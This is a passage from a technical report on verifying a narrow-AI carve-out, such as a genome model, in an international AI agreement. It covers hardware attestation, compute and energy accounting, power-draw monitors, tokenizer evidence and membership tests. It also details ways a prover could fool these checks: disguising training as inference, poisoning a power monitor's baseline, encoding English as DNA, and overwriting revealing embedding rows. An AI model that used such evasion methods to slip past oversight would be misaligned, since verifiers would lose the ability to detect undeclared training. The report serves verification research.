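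When the chip is switched on, secure boot allows it to run only approved system software. The chip also holds a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. After a training run, the system software can use this key to sign a certificate that records which code and data produced which model. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, then compares the hashes in the certificate with those in the declaration. Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot might also force the chip to certify everything it runs, so that a prover could not leave out a job. This would provide evidence of completeness for every chip the system covers.

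Someone still has to understand the code that a certificate refers to. If the declared program contains a disguised language-training routine, the chip will correctly certify that it ran the declared program. Baker and colleagues list recognizing disguised code, models and data among the unsolved problems.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the keys behind it. The chip's manufacturer normally approves the system software and vouches that each key belongs to a genuine chip. If an American developer declared a genome run on NVIDIA chips and China were the verifier, China would have to believe that the US government could not obtain NVIDIA's keys and forge certificates for runs that never took place. If the developer were Chinese and the verifier American, the United States might trust NVIDIA's keys but worry that Chinese engineers, who would have physical control of the chips, had extracted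 the private keys or altered the hardware. China might also worry that the chips contained hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

Both sides have reason to be cautious about the hardware's security. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the hardware are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough, though they say existing features might turn out to be adequate.

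### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the checking to a separate device attached to the AI chip or server. The device would observe the data entering and leaving the chip or server, compare it with the declared work, and report any discrepancy. Because the device doesn't have to train models, engineers can make it simpler than an AI chip and design it mainly for security.

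Both states would examine the same published design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they can transmit, to make sure they don't leak secrets. The verifier could use a supply chain it trusts, put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and inspect a random sample during use. Confirming from a scan that a finished chip matches its published design remains an open problem.

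Some versions would block forbidden work as well as report it. For the genome run, the device could let the chips train only with the declared code and on records that match the dataset's Merkle root. This would also make smuggled chips less useful, if the device were tamper-proof. But a state would be reluctant to install equipment that a rival could use to shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the verifier see each permission to run but not refuse it.

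Some of these monitoring devices could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware around them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special-purpose verification chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install across clusters. They expect an open design to take longer because rival states would first have to agree on it.

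## Reconciling declared size with compute and energy

Purpose-built verification chips are years away, but a verifier can already check whether a declared run is the right size for the machines that carried it out, without seeing the weights or the data. The verifier subtracts the compute that the declaration implies from the compute the chips could have performed, given their number, hours and electricity. The difference is the most undeclared training that the cluster could have done.

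### Drawing up the balance

For an ordinary transformer, the two sides are

declared operations = 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

available operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. The peak rate is the manufacturer's stated maximum speed for the chip, about 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Training runs operate well below the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate used for the model's training operations.

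Electricity gives a second estimate:

energy = chips × hours × power per chip × cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers.

Suppose the prover trains the genome model on 2,048 H100s and declares a utilisation of 40%. The chips then perform 8.1 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and the declared 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP take about 31 days. If each chip and its share of the server together draw one kilowatt, and the cooling overhead factor is 1.2, the run uses about 1,800 megawatt-hours.

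The chip count and the dates are fairly easy to confirm, but the prover reports the utilisation. The table shows what the same chips could have done in the same 31 days if utilisation had been higher than reported.

| True utilisation | Work done in 31 days (FLOP) | Unexplained remainder (FLOP) | Extra tokens for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.16 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| 40.4% | 2.18 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²² | 90 billion |
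| 45% | 2.43 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1.1 trillion |
| 50% | 2.70 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 2.3 trillion |

At 45%, the remainder is 27 times the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. Training on the 90 billion English tokens from the earlier example takes less than half a percentage point.

Timing the declared program can't rule out other work, because the prover may have written it to run slowly. The verifier has to estimate how fast a well-written program could have run on those chips, and treat the difference as room for other work. Some inefficiency is legitimate. For example, many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The extra two don't count towards utilisation, and a prover could falsely claim to recalculate. The estimate also depends on the number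 format, since an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

### Counting the operations

The factor of six is approximate even for transformers, because it leaves out the attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones. Donaghy and colleagues' utilisation figures for Open-1B imply about 11.2 billion operations per token, 16% more than the rule gives. An error of that size in the genome run would be 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the difference in compute between 40% and 45% utilisation.

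The rule fails for many scientific models because it assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. A protein structure model may keep a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and update each entry using every possible third amino acid. Doubling the length of the protein multiplies that part of the work by eight without changing the number of parameters. The model may also pass its own output back through the network several times. Graph networks, which some weather models use, apply the same weights to every connection between neighbouring points, so the compute depends on the number of connections. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise, and its developer may train it on many noisy copies of each record.

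For these models, a verifier has to count operations from the code. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations, so a program can add up the operations in one training step as the step runs. A verifier that is already replaying sampled steps can do this with almost no extra computation. It should include both short and long records, because the computation they require may differ greatly.

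### The balance for Open-1B

Open-1B shows how large the remainder can be in an honest run. The model was trained for 27.8 days on 48 H100s in six servers, at a utilisation that Donaghy and colleagues estimate was about 5%. The table compares this with what standard PyTorch software achieved on the same servers.

| Software | Tokens per second | Utilisation | Tokens possible in 27.8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
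| Reproducible, hashing every step | 169,000 | 4% | 400 billion |
| Reproducible, no hashing | 217,000 | 5.1% | 520 billion |
| PyTorch on all six servers together | 1,136,000 | 26.6% | 2.7 trillion |
| PyTorch on each server separately | 1,728,000 | 40.5% | 4.2 trillion |

The 4% and the last row are calculated from their other measurements. PyTorch was less efficient across six servers because this cluster had a slow network between them.

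A verifier who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not rule out that the cluster had done nearly seven times the declared work, or about ten times if each server had trained its own model. The MIRI draft would not require a report for Open-1B's 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it would for the remaining capacity, which is more than 2 × 10²² FLOP at PyTorch's six-server speed.

If the slow program occupied every chip for the whole period, the chips could not have run anything else. The verifier therefore has to establish which software was running, and replay cannot show this, because a faster program could produce exactly the same weights. Hashing alone took 5.6 days over the whole run, and a prover that secretly found a way to hash on the GPUs could save most of that time. In 5.6 days, PyTorch could train a second model of the same size on 550 billion tokens, more than Open-1B was trained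 on in total.

The verifier could require the prover to publish each step's hash as soon as the step ends. The prover then couldn't finish early unnoticed, but it could still use the idle seconds within each step. Until reproducible software becomes faster, it will therefore be hard to have both replayability and a tight compute balance.

### Why electricity is a loose limit

Electricity use tracks useful work only loosely. Open-1B's chips drew an average of 350 watts, about half their maximum, with peaks of roughly 485 watts, but performed arithmetic at only a twentieth of their peak rate. They used about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation, while an H100 running at its full 700 watts and 40% utilisation uses 1.8 picojoules. At that efficiency, the energy used for Open-1B could have powered more than five times as much training.

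Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. Their limit on the hidden work has the form

(uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation.

In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work runs at the low end of the 16-bit range while the verifier has to allow for the high end, the difference is enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

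In the worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity at its peak 16-bit rate. This assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. There may be no single schedule that reaches this limit, so Kimpson and colleagues also built a cheating run that used the same energy as an honest one. It hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, nearly twice as much as it declared.

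If the verifier also re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, the worst case for hidden work falls to about 34% of capacity. But this works only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can establish. Without it, the limit stays near 100%. Two further assumptions lower the limit to 5.9%: that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two measured transformer workloads, and that the chip never sits cold and idle. For the genome cluster, 5.9% would still be 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 32 times the reporting threshold.

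Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could reasonably assume that hidden training of a frontier model would use 16-bit numbers, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66. Open-1B is a reason for caution about that assumption, because it learned with much of its arithmetic done in 8 bits. All these energy measurements were taken on single chips of the same type, using the chips' own energy counters. An outside meter's readings would also include cooling and power conversion, which adds uncertainty. In the genome example, training on an extra 1% of data would use about 18 megawatt-hours, and a cooling overhead of 1.21 instead of 1.20 would explain most of that increase.

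Utility records are even less precise. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which doesn't distinguish it from other industrial users. They also note that an operator can generate its own power. The genome cluster would draw about a quarter as much power as the 10,000-H100 site.

### Recognising the type of work

Rapid changes in a chip's current reveal more about its workload than its total energy use does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights.

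They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most successful disguise mixed small LoRA updates into ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught it only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but a rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28 to 69% slower than ordinary fine-tuning, so a prover using them would need a larger remainder to hide the same amount of training.

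Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) trained a monitor only on declared work and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The tests used one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters.

The declared work in that experiment was inference and idling. For an approved genome run, the monitor would have to learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson tested a similar change as a form of sabotage. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the test runs, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Training the genome model on English would use the same sequence of matrix multiplications as training it on DNA, so the current would probably look almost the same,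 though no one has published a test of this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole facility by looking for the rhythm of training steps in its total power draw. So far the evidence comes from simulated power traces.

### How much compute a dataset can absorb

A declared run can also be too large for its own dataset. Rearranging the first formula gives the number of passes that a declaration implies:

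epochs = declared operations / (6 × parameters × tokens)

A protein model with 3 billion parameters might be trained on UniRef50, whose 60 million sequences make 18 billion tokens at an average length of 300 amino acids. One pass through the database takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the prover asked for an exemption to use 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be enough for about 3,100 passes.

That is far more than such a model could use. Published protein models have made four passes over UniRef50 and eight over a set of structures. For language models, repeating text for up to about four passes is nearly as useful as adding fresh text, but further passes help less. Training the protein model for eight passes would take only 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no exemption. The verifier should then suspect a larger model, more data or another use for the chips. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly compared imports of bacterial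 growth medium with what the country's hospitals could use.

Each field needs its own limit. A weather model that trains for 300,000 steps on 32 snapshots at a time draws 9.6 million snapshots, which is about 180 passes through 36 years of ERA5 data at six-hour intervals. This can be reasonable, because each snapshot covers up to a million points on the globe and the model may be trained on forecasts of different lengths from the same starting point. In medical imaging, randomly cropping or rotating the images also makes further passes more useful.

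The prover's checkpoints help resolve doubtful cases. If the loss on unseen data stopped improving after ten passes and the run continued for a thousand, the prover should have to explain why. The verifier can replay steps from the later passes. If the results match the checkpoints, the prover wasted the compute but probably did not use it for something else. The genome run passes this test easily because it goes through its 9 trillion tokens only once.

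### Honest remainders

Even an honest developer uses far more compute than its final run requires. Open-1B's chips were not training for 1.7 of the run's 29.5 calendar days. An earlier attempt developed a fault after about 116 billion tokens, and the team had to find the cause and start again. Donaghy and colleagues also trained the PyTorch comparison model on 400 billion tokens. Together, the failed attempt and the comparison model used more tokens than the declared run.

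Developers also search for good settings, usually with many small models, and test checkpoints during training. Testing uses less compute than training, but repeated tests add up. If the genome developer tested 5,000 checkpoints on 18 million tokens of unseen DNA each, the tests would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the reporting threshold.

A fixed compute allowance for abandoned runs, searches and tests would be easy to administer, but a dishonest prover could use it to cheat. For the genome run, a 10 percent allowance would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It would be safer to treat each abandoned run, search and test as a declared job, with its own code, data and saved results, and to replay a sample.

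*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier re-runs some of the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. The genome run takes about 1.5 million chip-hours. A hidden run at the reporting threshold would need about 7,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so the register would have to account for more than 99.5% of the cluster's time.

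### Auditing compute logs

In November 2026, two proposals set out how to audit a whole company's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outsiders check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and rule out hidden compute elsewhere.

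In the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, the company logs every workload in GPU-hours, with its owner, the type of chip and the time. For each research job, it also records the code, the datasets and any further jobs that job started. The company then sorts the jobs into categories, estimates how much compute stood idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. A carve-out would need another category for exempt runs. Auditors could compare the logged code and datasets with the declaration.

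A prover could divide an undeclared run into many small jobs with harmless labels. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could probably detect workloads split up to avoid regulation. This helps when the prover rents its chips, because the provider has its own records, but not when the prover is a state that owns its data centres and writes all the logs itself.

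Dean and Larsen's estimated error of about 6% assumes measures beyond the basic procedure, which they think would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. The 6% figure applies to how a company divides up its compute, so it is little help in judging whether any one run is genuine.

For a large company, a 6% error is a lot of compute. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in 31 days, and 6% of that is nearly three times the compute of the whole genome run. Requiring exempt runs to use a separate, closely watched cluster would make the error much smaller in absolute terms. But on the genome cluster alone, 6% is still 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 540 billion tokens. A 6% error would stay below the reporting threshold only if the cluster performed no more than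 about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which the genome cluster would reach in two and a half days.

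## Architecture, tokenizer and input-output format as evidence

Compute accounting puts an upper bound on how much undeclared training a cluster could have done, but it doesn't show what kind of training it was. The model's code and architecture give some evidence of the kind, and an inspector can read them without running any tests. The prover can disclose the dimensions of every layer while keeping the weights secret. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have to read the code anyway to compare it with the list of approved techniques.

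### Tokenizer, embedding table and output head

A network calculates only with numbers, so a sequence model has to convert its input into numbers and its numerical results into output. The tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and gives each one a number, and the vocabulary is the full list of tokens. In an example from *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634. The embedding table has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the matching row for each token it reads. The middle layers process these rows, and the output head turns the result into a prediction. In a language model, the output head is a second table with one row per token, which is used to score every possible next token. Some models use a single table for both the embedding and the output head (tied embeddings).

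The input and output ends can be a tiny part of the model. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, closely resembles the genome example. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that it has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens using 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its embedding table has 512 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, with 8,192 weights per row. That makes 4.2 million weights, or 0.01% of the model. The other layers could have exactly the same dimensions in a model of English.

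### Four scientific formats

| Model | Input | Output | What English text would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | Amino-acid letters | The letters hidden from it | Capital letters, without J |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | Single characters | The next character | No change |
| AlphaFold 3 (structures) | Sequences and small molecules | A position in space for every atom | A code that turns letters into atom positions, or a new head |
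| GraphCast (weather) | Two states of the atmosphere on a global grid | The state six hours later | A numerical code at both ends, or new layers there |

ESM-2's small vocabulary is enough to encode English. Its settings file, *tokenizer config*, numbers the tokens from 0 to 32, including markers for hidden and unknown symbols. The alphabet in Meta's *FAPM / esm /constants.py* has every letter except J, because biologists use extra letters for rare or ambiguous amino acids, and it also has a full stop and a hyphen. A prover could write English in capitals, with hyphens for spaces and I in place of J, and train the model on it with the same code. The training objective, filling in hidden letters, teaches a model a good deal about language, although models trained this way are poor at writing long passages. ESMC, a newer member of the family, has the same objective, according to Hugging Face's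 *ESMC* (2026).

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is much harder to train on language. Its training program aligns the predicted and true structures before comparing them, so a prover would have to encode letters in the positions of atoms relative to each other. Long passages would also take a lot of compute, because the model processes every pair of tokens. But a model that outputs coordinates can still contain a component that could learn text, such as the ESM-2 model beneath the structure layers of ESMFold, Meta's structure predictor.

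GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, handles 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe. A prover could in principle replace temperatures with codes for letters, but the model would have to produce the next page of text all at once, so it couldn't base each word on the earlier words on that page. GraphCast also has only about 37 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Evo 2. Some other weather models use transformer layers, which would be easier to reuse for text.

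The format is therefore strong evidence when the model is a weather or structure model, but weak evidence when it is a sequence model, because developers of sequence models often take the whole design from language modelling. Carbon-3B, a genome model, runs on the unmodified code for Llama, Meta's family of language models, according to Hugging Face's *Carbon-3B*. CladeTeam's *CENO-1B-base* describes a DNA model built on Nemotron-H, an architecture NVIDIA developed for language.

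### Evo 2's tokenizer accepts English

Evo 2's tokenizer represents each character by its ASCII code, so A is 65, C is 67, G is 71 and T is 84. A sample record in NVIDIA's *Evo2 Data Preparation* begins 67, 84, 71, 71, 65, which is CTGGA. The tokenizer would encode the word "The" as 84, 104, 101, using the same token for its first letter as for the DNA base thymine.

Evo 2's tokenizer does not check that its input is DNA. The source code in NVIDIA's *Tokenizer* can reject sequences that are too long and skip empty ones, but it does not check for non-DNA characters. According to NVIDIA's *core.tokenizers.text.libraries.bytelevel_tokenizer*, this type of tokenizer can handle arbitrary text. A prover could therefore train Evo 2 on English without changing the model or the tokenizer.

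A model with a vocabulary of single bytes can still learn language well. EvaByte, which has 6.5 billion parameters, was trained on 1.5 trillion bytes of text, mathematics and code. University of Hong Kong and SambaNova's *EvaByte* reports that the model rivals open language models that use ordinary tokenizers.

Other genome tokenizers are stricter. The Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA in blocks of six letters. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 such blocks, and *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) gives the model's vocabulary as 4,107 tokens, which leaves 11 other tokens. Li and von Werra (2025) point out in *Tokenization with Character Resolution* that the same scheme would be impractical for ordinary text, since 26 letters make about 309 million blocks of six.

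Any DNA tokenizer will accept English that the prover has first encoded in DNA letters. A sequence of four DNA letters has 256 possible combinations, enough to represent any byte. The encoded text takes up more space, so the format affects how much English fits into the 90 billion undeclared tokens of the genome example. The original estimate of 70 billion words assumed tokens suited to English.

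| How the English enters the model | Bytes of text per token | Words in 90 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer built for English | 4.4 | 70 billion |
| DNA letters, six per token | 1.5 | 24 billion |
| Plain characters, one per token | 1 | 16 billion |
| DNA letters, one per token | 0.25 | 4 billion |

To disguise all 70 billion words as DNA for a model with single-letter tokens, the prover would need 1.6 trillion tokens, or about 18% of the run. A share that large is much harder to hide from someone who samples records or checks whether the declared training accounts for the compute used.

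Plain text is easy to rule out in the declared dataset. A program can count how often each token number occurs in all 9 trillion tokens, which takes little more work than hashing them, and report any number not on a short approved list. The list has to allow for legitimate labels, because Brixi and colleagues inserted organism names such as "D__BACTERIA" and "G__ESCHERICHIA" into the DNA in the later part of training, with separators between them. They also used "@" and "#" to join sequences, and lowercase letters to mark repetitive DNA during the first 3 trillion tokens. The program could compare every label with a public list of species and reject any that don't match.

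### Traces in the embedding table

Training changes the embedding table in ways that depend on which tokens the model has seen. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this to find tokens that are in a language model's vocabulary but barely occurred in its training data.

In the input table, the data affect a row only when its token appears. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the rows of unused tokens drift towards zero. In the output table, every row affects the predictions at every step. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others. If a token never comes next, training only lowers its score, so the rows of all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. The method averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused, then measures the angle between that average and each other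 row. It uses this angle for models with tied embeddings, and mainly the length of the input rows for the rest.

A verifier could use the same measurements to look for symbols that should be unused but aren't. Evo 2's tokenizer can map bytes of text to only 256 of the 512 rows, so most of the others would serve as a reference for unused rows. The row for a lowercase "e" should look like them. If it looks well trained, the model has probably seen text. In a protein model, the row for the letter O would be worth checking, because O stands for an extremely rare amino acid but is one of the most common letters in English.

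The organism names in Evo 2's data complicate the test because they use ordinary capital letters, and an honest run therefore also trains the input rows for those letters. But Brixi and colleagues excluded the names from the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. If a model of this kind has a separate output table, the output rows for most capital letters should still look unused, and training on hidden English text in capitals would change them.

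No published study appears to have tried this check on a scientific model. The check would also miss English rewritten as DNA, which uses only the rows for A, C, G and T. A prover could also overwrite the revealing rows after training and keep the originals in a file of about 8 megabytes, so the inspector should read the embedding table from checkpoints that the prover has already committed to. If the prover hashes each part of a checkpoint separately, it can show the inspector the embedding table and keep the other 99.99% of the model private.

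### Unexplained capacity

A vocabulary much larger than the domain needs is a warning sign, but honest developers have several reasons for one. *HGDNA* (2026) describes a DNA model with 5,130 tokens, 1,024 of them reserved for labelling categories. *An overview of self-supervised deep learning applications to molecular data* explains that DNAGPT has tokens for numbers and for instructions such as "Human" or "Bovine" so that it can predict measurements as well as sequences.

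Carbon-3B is the hardest case for an inspector. Hugging Face trained it on DNA and RNA, but its vocabulary has about 156,000 tokens, and its DNA blocks need only 4,096 of them. Most of the others come from the English vocabulary of Qwen3, a language model developed in China. Hugging Face kept the English tokens so that the model could later be trained on both DNA and English, which it believes is where genome models should converge. The embedding table has 3,072 numbers per row and about 480 million weights in total, of which the DNA blocks account for 13 million. By the usual rule, training took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required approval.

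A carve-out could reasonably forbid such vocabularies in exempt runs. A developer would lose little on the declared task, because in Li and von Werra's comparison, fixed blocks of six letters recovered DNA sequences better than the variable-length tokens that language models use. An inspector who finds a borrowed vocabulary should also compare the run's first checkpoint with the model the vocabulary came from, in case the developer borrowed the weights too.

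Layers with no role in the declared task are another possible trace. A genome model has no use for an image encoder, or for a second output head that scores answers. Unneeded parts would be harder to spot in a model like CENO-1B, which has eight alternative sub-networks, called experts, at some of its layers and uses two of them for each token. An inspector could run such a model on the declared data and count how often each expert is active. If one were almost never active on DNA, the prover should explain what it was for. This idea is only plausible so far, and experts can also go unused because training went badly.

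Size and context length, the number of tokens a model can consider at once, are even weaker evidence. Evo 2's million-token context would be remarkable in a language model, but there is a good reason for it in a DNA model. Li and von Werra note that one human gene can span more than 190,000 bases and that distant stretches of DNA help to control genes. Comparing models with their predecessors would also have flagged Evo 2, because it used about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1. Brixi and colleagues' figures show that large biological models are no longer unusual. They estimate that training ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a weather model with 40 billion parameters would be much harder to explain.

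### Moving a trained network to a new kind of data

An honestly declared narrow model could still be a useful starting point for a general one, if what it learned carries over. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a language model to narrow tasks. The researchers took GPT-2, trained only on text, froze its main layers, and retrained the input and output layers, the weights that mark each token's position, and some small scaling weights. The adapted model did about as well as networks trained from scratch on tasks including arithmetic, image recognition and protein fold classification.

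This shows that the middle layers of a transformer can work with more than one kind of symbol. It is weaker evidence that transfer would help a prover cheat, because a prover with enough chips could get comparable results on those tasks by training from scratch. Learning English is also a much larger task than any of those.

More recent genome models acquire skills that aren't specific to biology. Brixi and colleagues hid a random string of 100 DNA letters in up to a million other random letters, then repeated the string at the end. Evo 2's predictions for the repeat depended on the hidden copy, so the model had learned to look up earlier material even when that material had no biological meaning. In a similar test with a 24-letter string hidden in a real genome, Carbon-3B succeeded 79% of the time at a distance of up to 393,000 bases. A language model needs the same skill to reuse a name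 from an earlier page. But neither experiment measured how much training on English would be saved by starting from a genome model, which anyone designing a carve-out would need to know.

### Changing the format after inspection

Replacing a tokenizer takes very little programming. The tokenizer is a single setting in NVIDIA's data-preparation script for Evo 2, and the alternatives include several designed for ordinary text, although NVIDIA has not tested them with Evo 2 and offers them only for experiments. The prover then adds a new embedding table and output head. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and rows of 8,192 numbers, each would have about 410 million weights, or 1% of the model's total.

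The new weights still need training. If the prover freezes the middle layers, each token takes about four operations per parameter instead of six, because the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. With 10²² FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows without a report, the prover could train the new ends of a 40-billion-parameter model on about 60 billion tokens. Nobody has shown how good the resulting language model would be. The prover could also use the same compute to train a small language model from scratch, so the narrow model increases the risk only if starting from it gives a meaningfully better result.

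The same conversion would benefit the prover less with AlphaFold 3 or GraphCast. The prover would have to discard the layers that produce coordinates or grid values, and the remaining layers are designed to process pairs of molecular tokens or neighbouring points on a globe.

An inspection of the format therefore covers one version of the model on one date. Replay can confirm that the inspected tokenizer and head were used in the sampled steps, but a later conversion would not appear in the original transcript. For sequence models, the verifier also needs control over who can copy the weights, or a test of how quickly the model learns language with further training.

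## Testing the finished model for undeclared text

An inspector can tell from a sequence model's format that it could learn English, but not whether the prover trained it on English text. A verifier with the final weights can look for evidence of such training in the model's predictions. Most research on this comes from copyright and privacy disputes, in which someone suspects that a developer trained a model on particular documents. These tests only partly suit a carve-out, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for.

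### Membership tests

A membership test asks whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version calculates the model's loss on the record x and answers yes if

loss(x) < γ

where γ is a fixed threshold. To allow for passages that are easy for any language model to predict, the tester can use a reference model that did not train on the record:

R(x) = reference model's loss on x − tested model's loss on x

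A high R suggests that the tested model trained on the record.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a stronger version, the likelihood-ratio attack. The tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and notes how the losses vary in each group. The score is

Λ(x) = probability of the observed loss if the model trained on x / probability of that loss if it did not

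Suppose the loss averages 2.45 in models trained on the record and 2.50 in the others, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the tested model has a loss of 2.42, Λ is about 3, so this loss is about three times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not.

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that a test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Lowering the score needed to flag a record raises both rates. Researchers often summarise the trade-off as the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record that wasn't in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini and colleagues argued that the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less is more informative, because a test can do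 fairly well on average without confidently identifying any record.

### Results on language models

Early results on language models looked promising, partly because of how researchers chose the records. One popular benchmark used older Wikipedia articles as training records and articles from 2023 onwards as non-training records. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that a leading test had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark, but only about 0.5 when all the articles came from the same period. When they replaced the older articles with equally old ones that the model had never trained on, the AUC was still 0.7, so the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

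*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a similar finding by Duan and colleagues, who tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. With a fair comparison, the results were barely better than chance. They attributed this to the huge training corpus, which the models went through about once, and to near-duplicates that make training records hard to distinguish from others.

Weak tests might also have been to blame. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them for each likelihood-ratio attack (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). With one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. Repetition made detection easier. For a 140-million-parameter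 model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Results on larger models have not been much different. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68.

Fine-tuning can leave a much stronger trace, because it usually involves several passes over a small dataset and the original model makes a good reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports detecting 82.6% of the news passages used to fine-tune all of GPT-2's weights, at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 1.5% when the fine-tuning used LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A prover that used LoRA to train a finished narrow model on undeclared text would therefore be harder to catch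 this way.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training. The only change was to add one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The official model, trained on the same data without these documents, served as the reference.

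For documents that were new to the model and were used in training once, the test's AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 3.8% of them, and a refined version detected 8.8%. If 5% of the documents under suspicion had been in the training data, only 17% of those the simpler test flagged would have been true positives. For scientific papers, detection rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the last figures are based on only about 100 pairs each.

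### Bounding false accusations

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object that an outsider cannot know how often such a test accuses an honest developer. The relevant rate is

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags x, if the developer trained on the same data without x

Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without x, but outsiders usually know neither the training data nor the procedure. Testing other documents instead does not solve the problem, because they may differ from x in ways unrelated to training.

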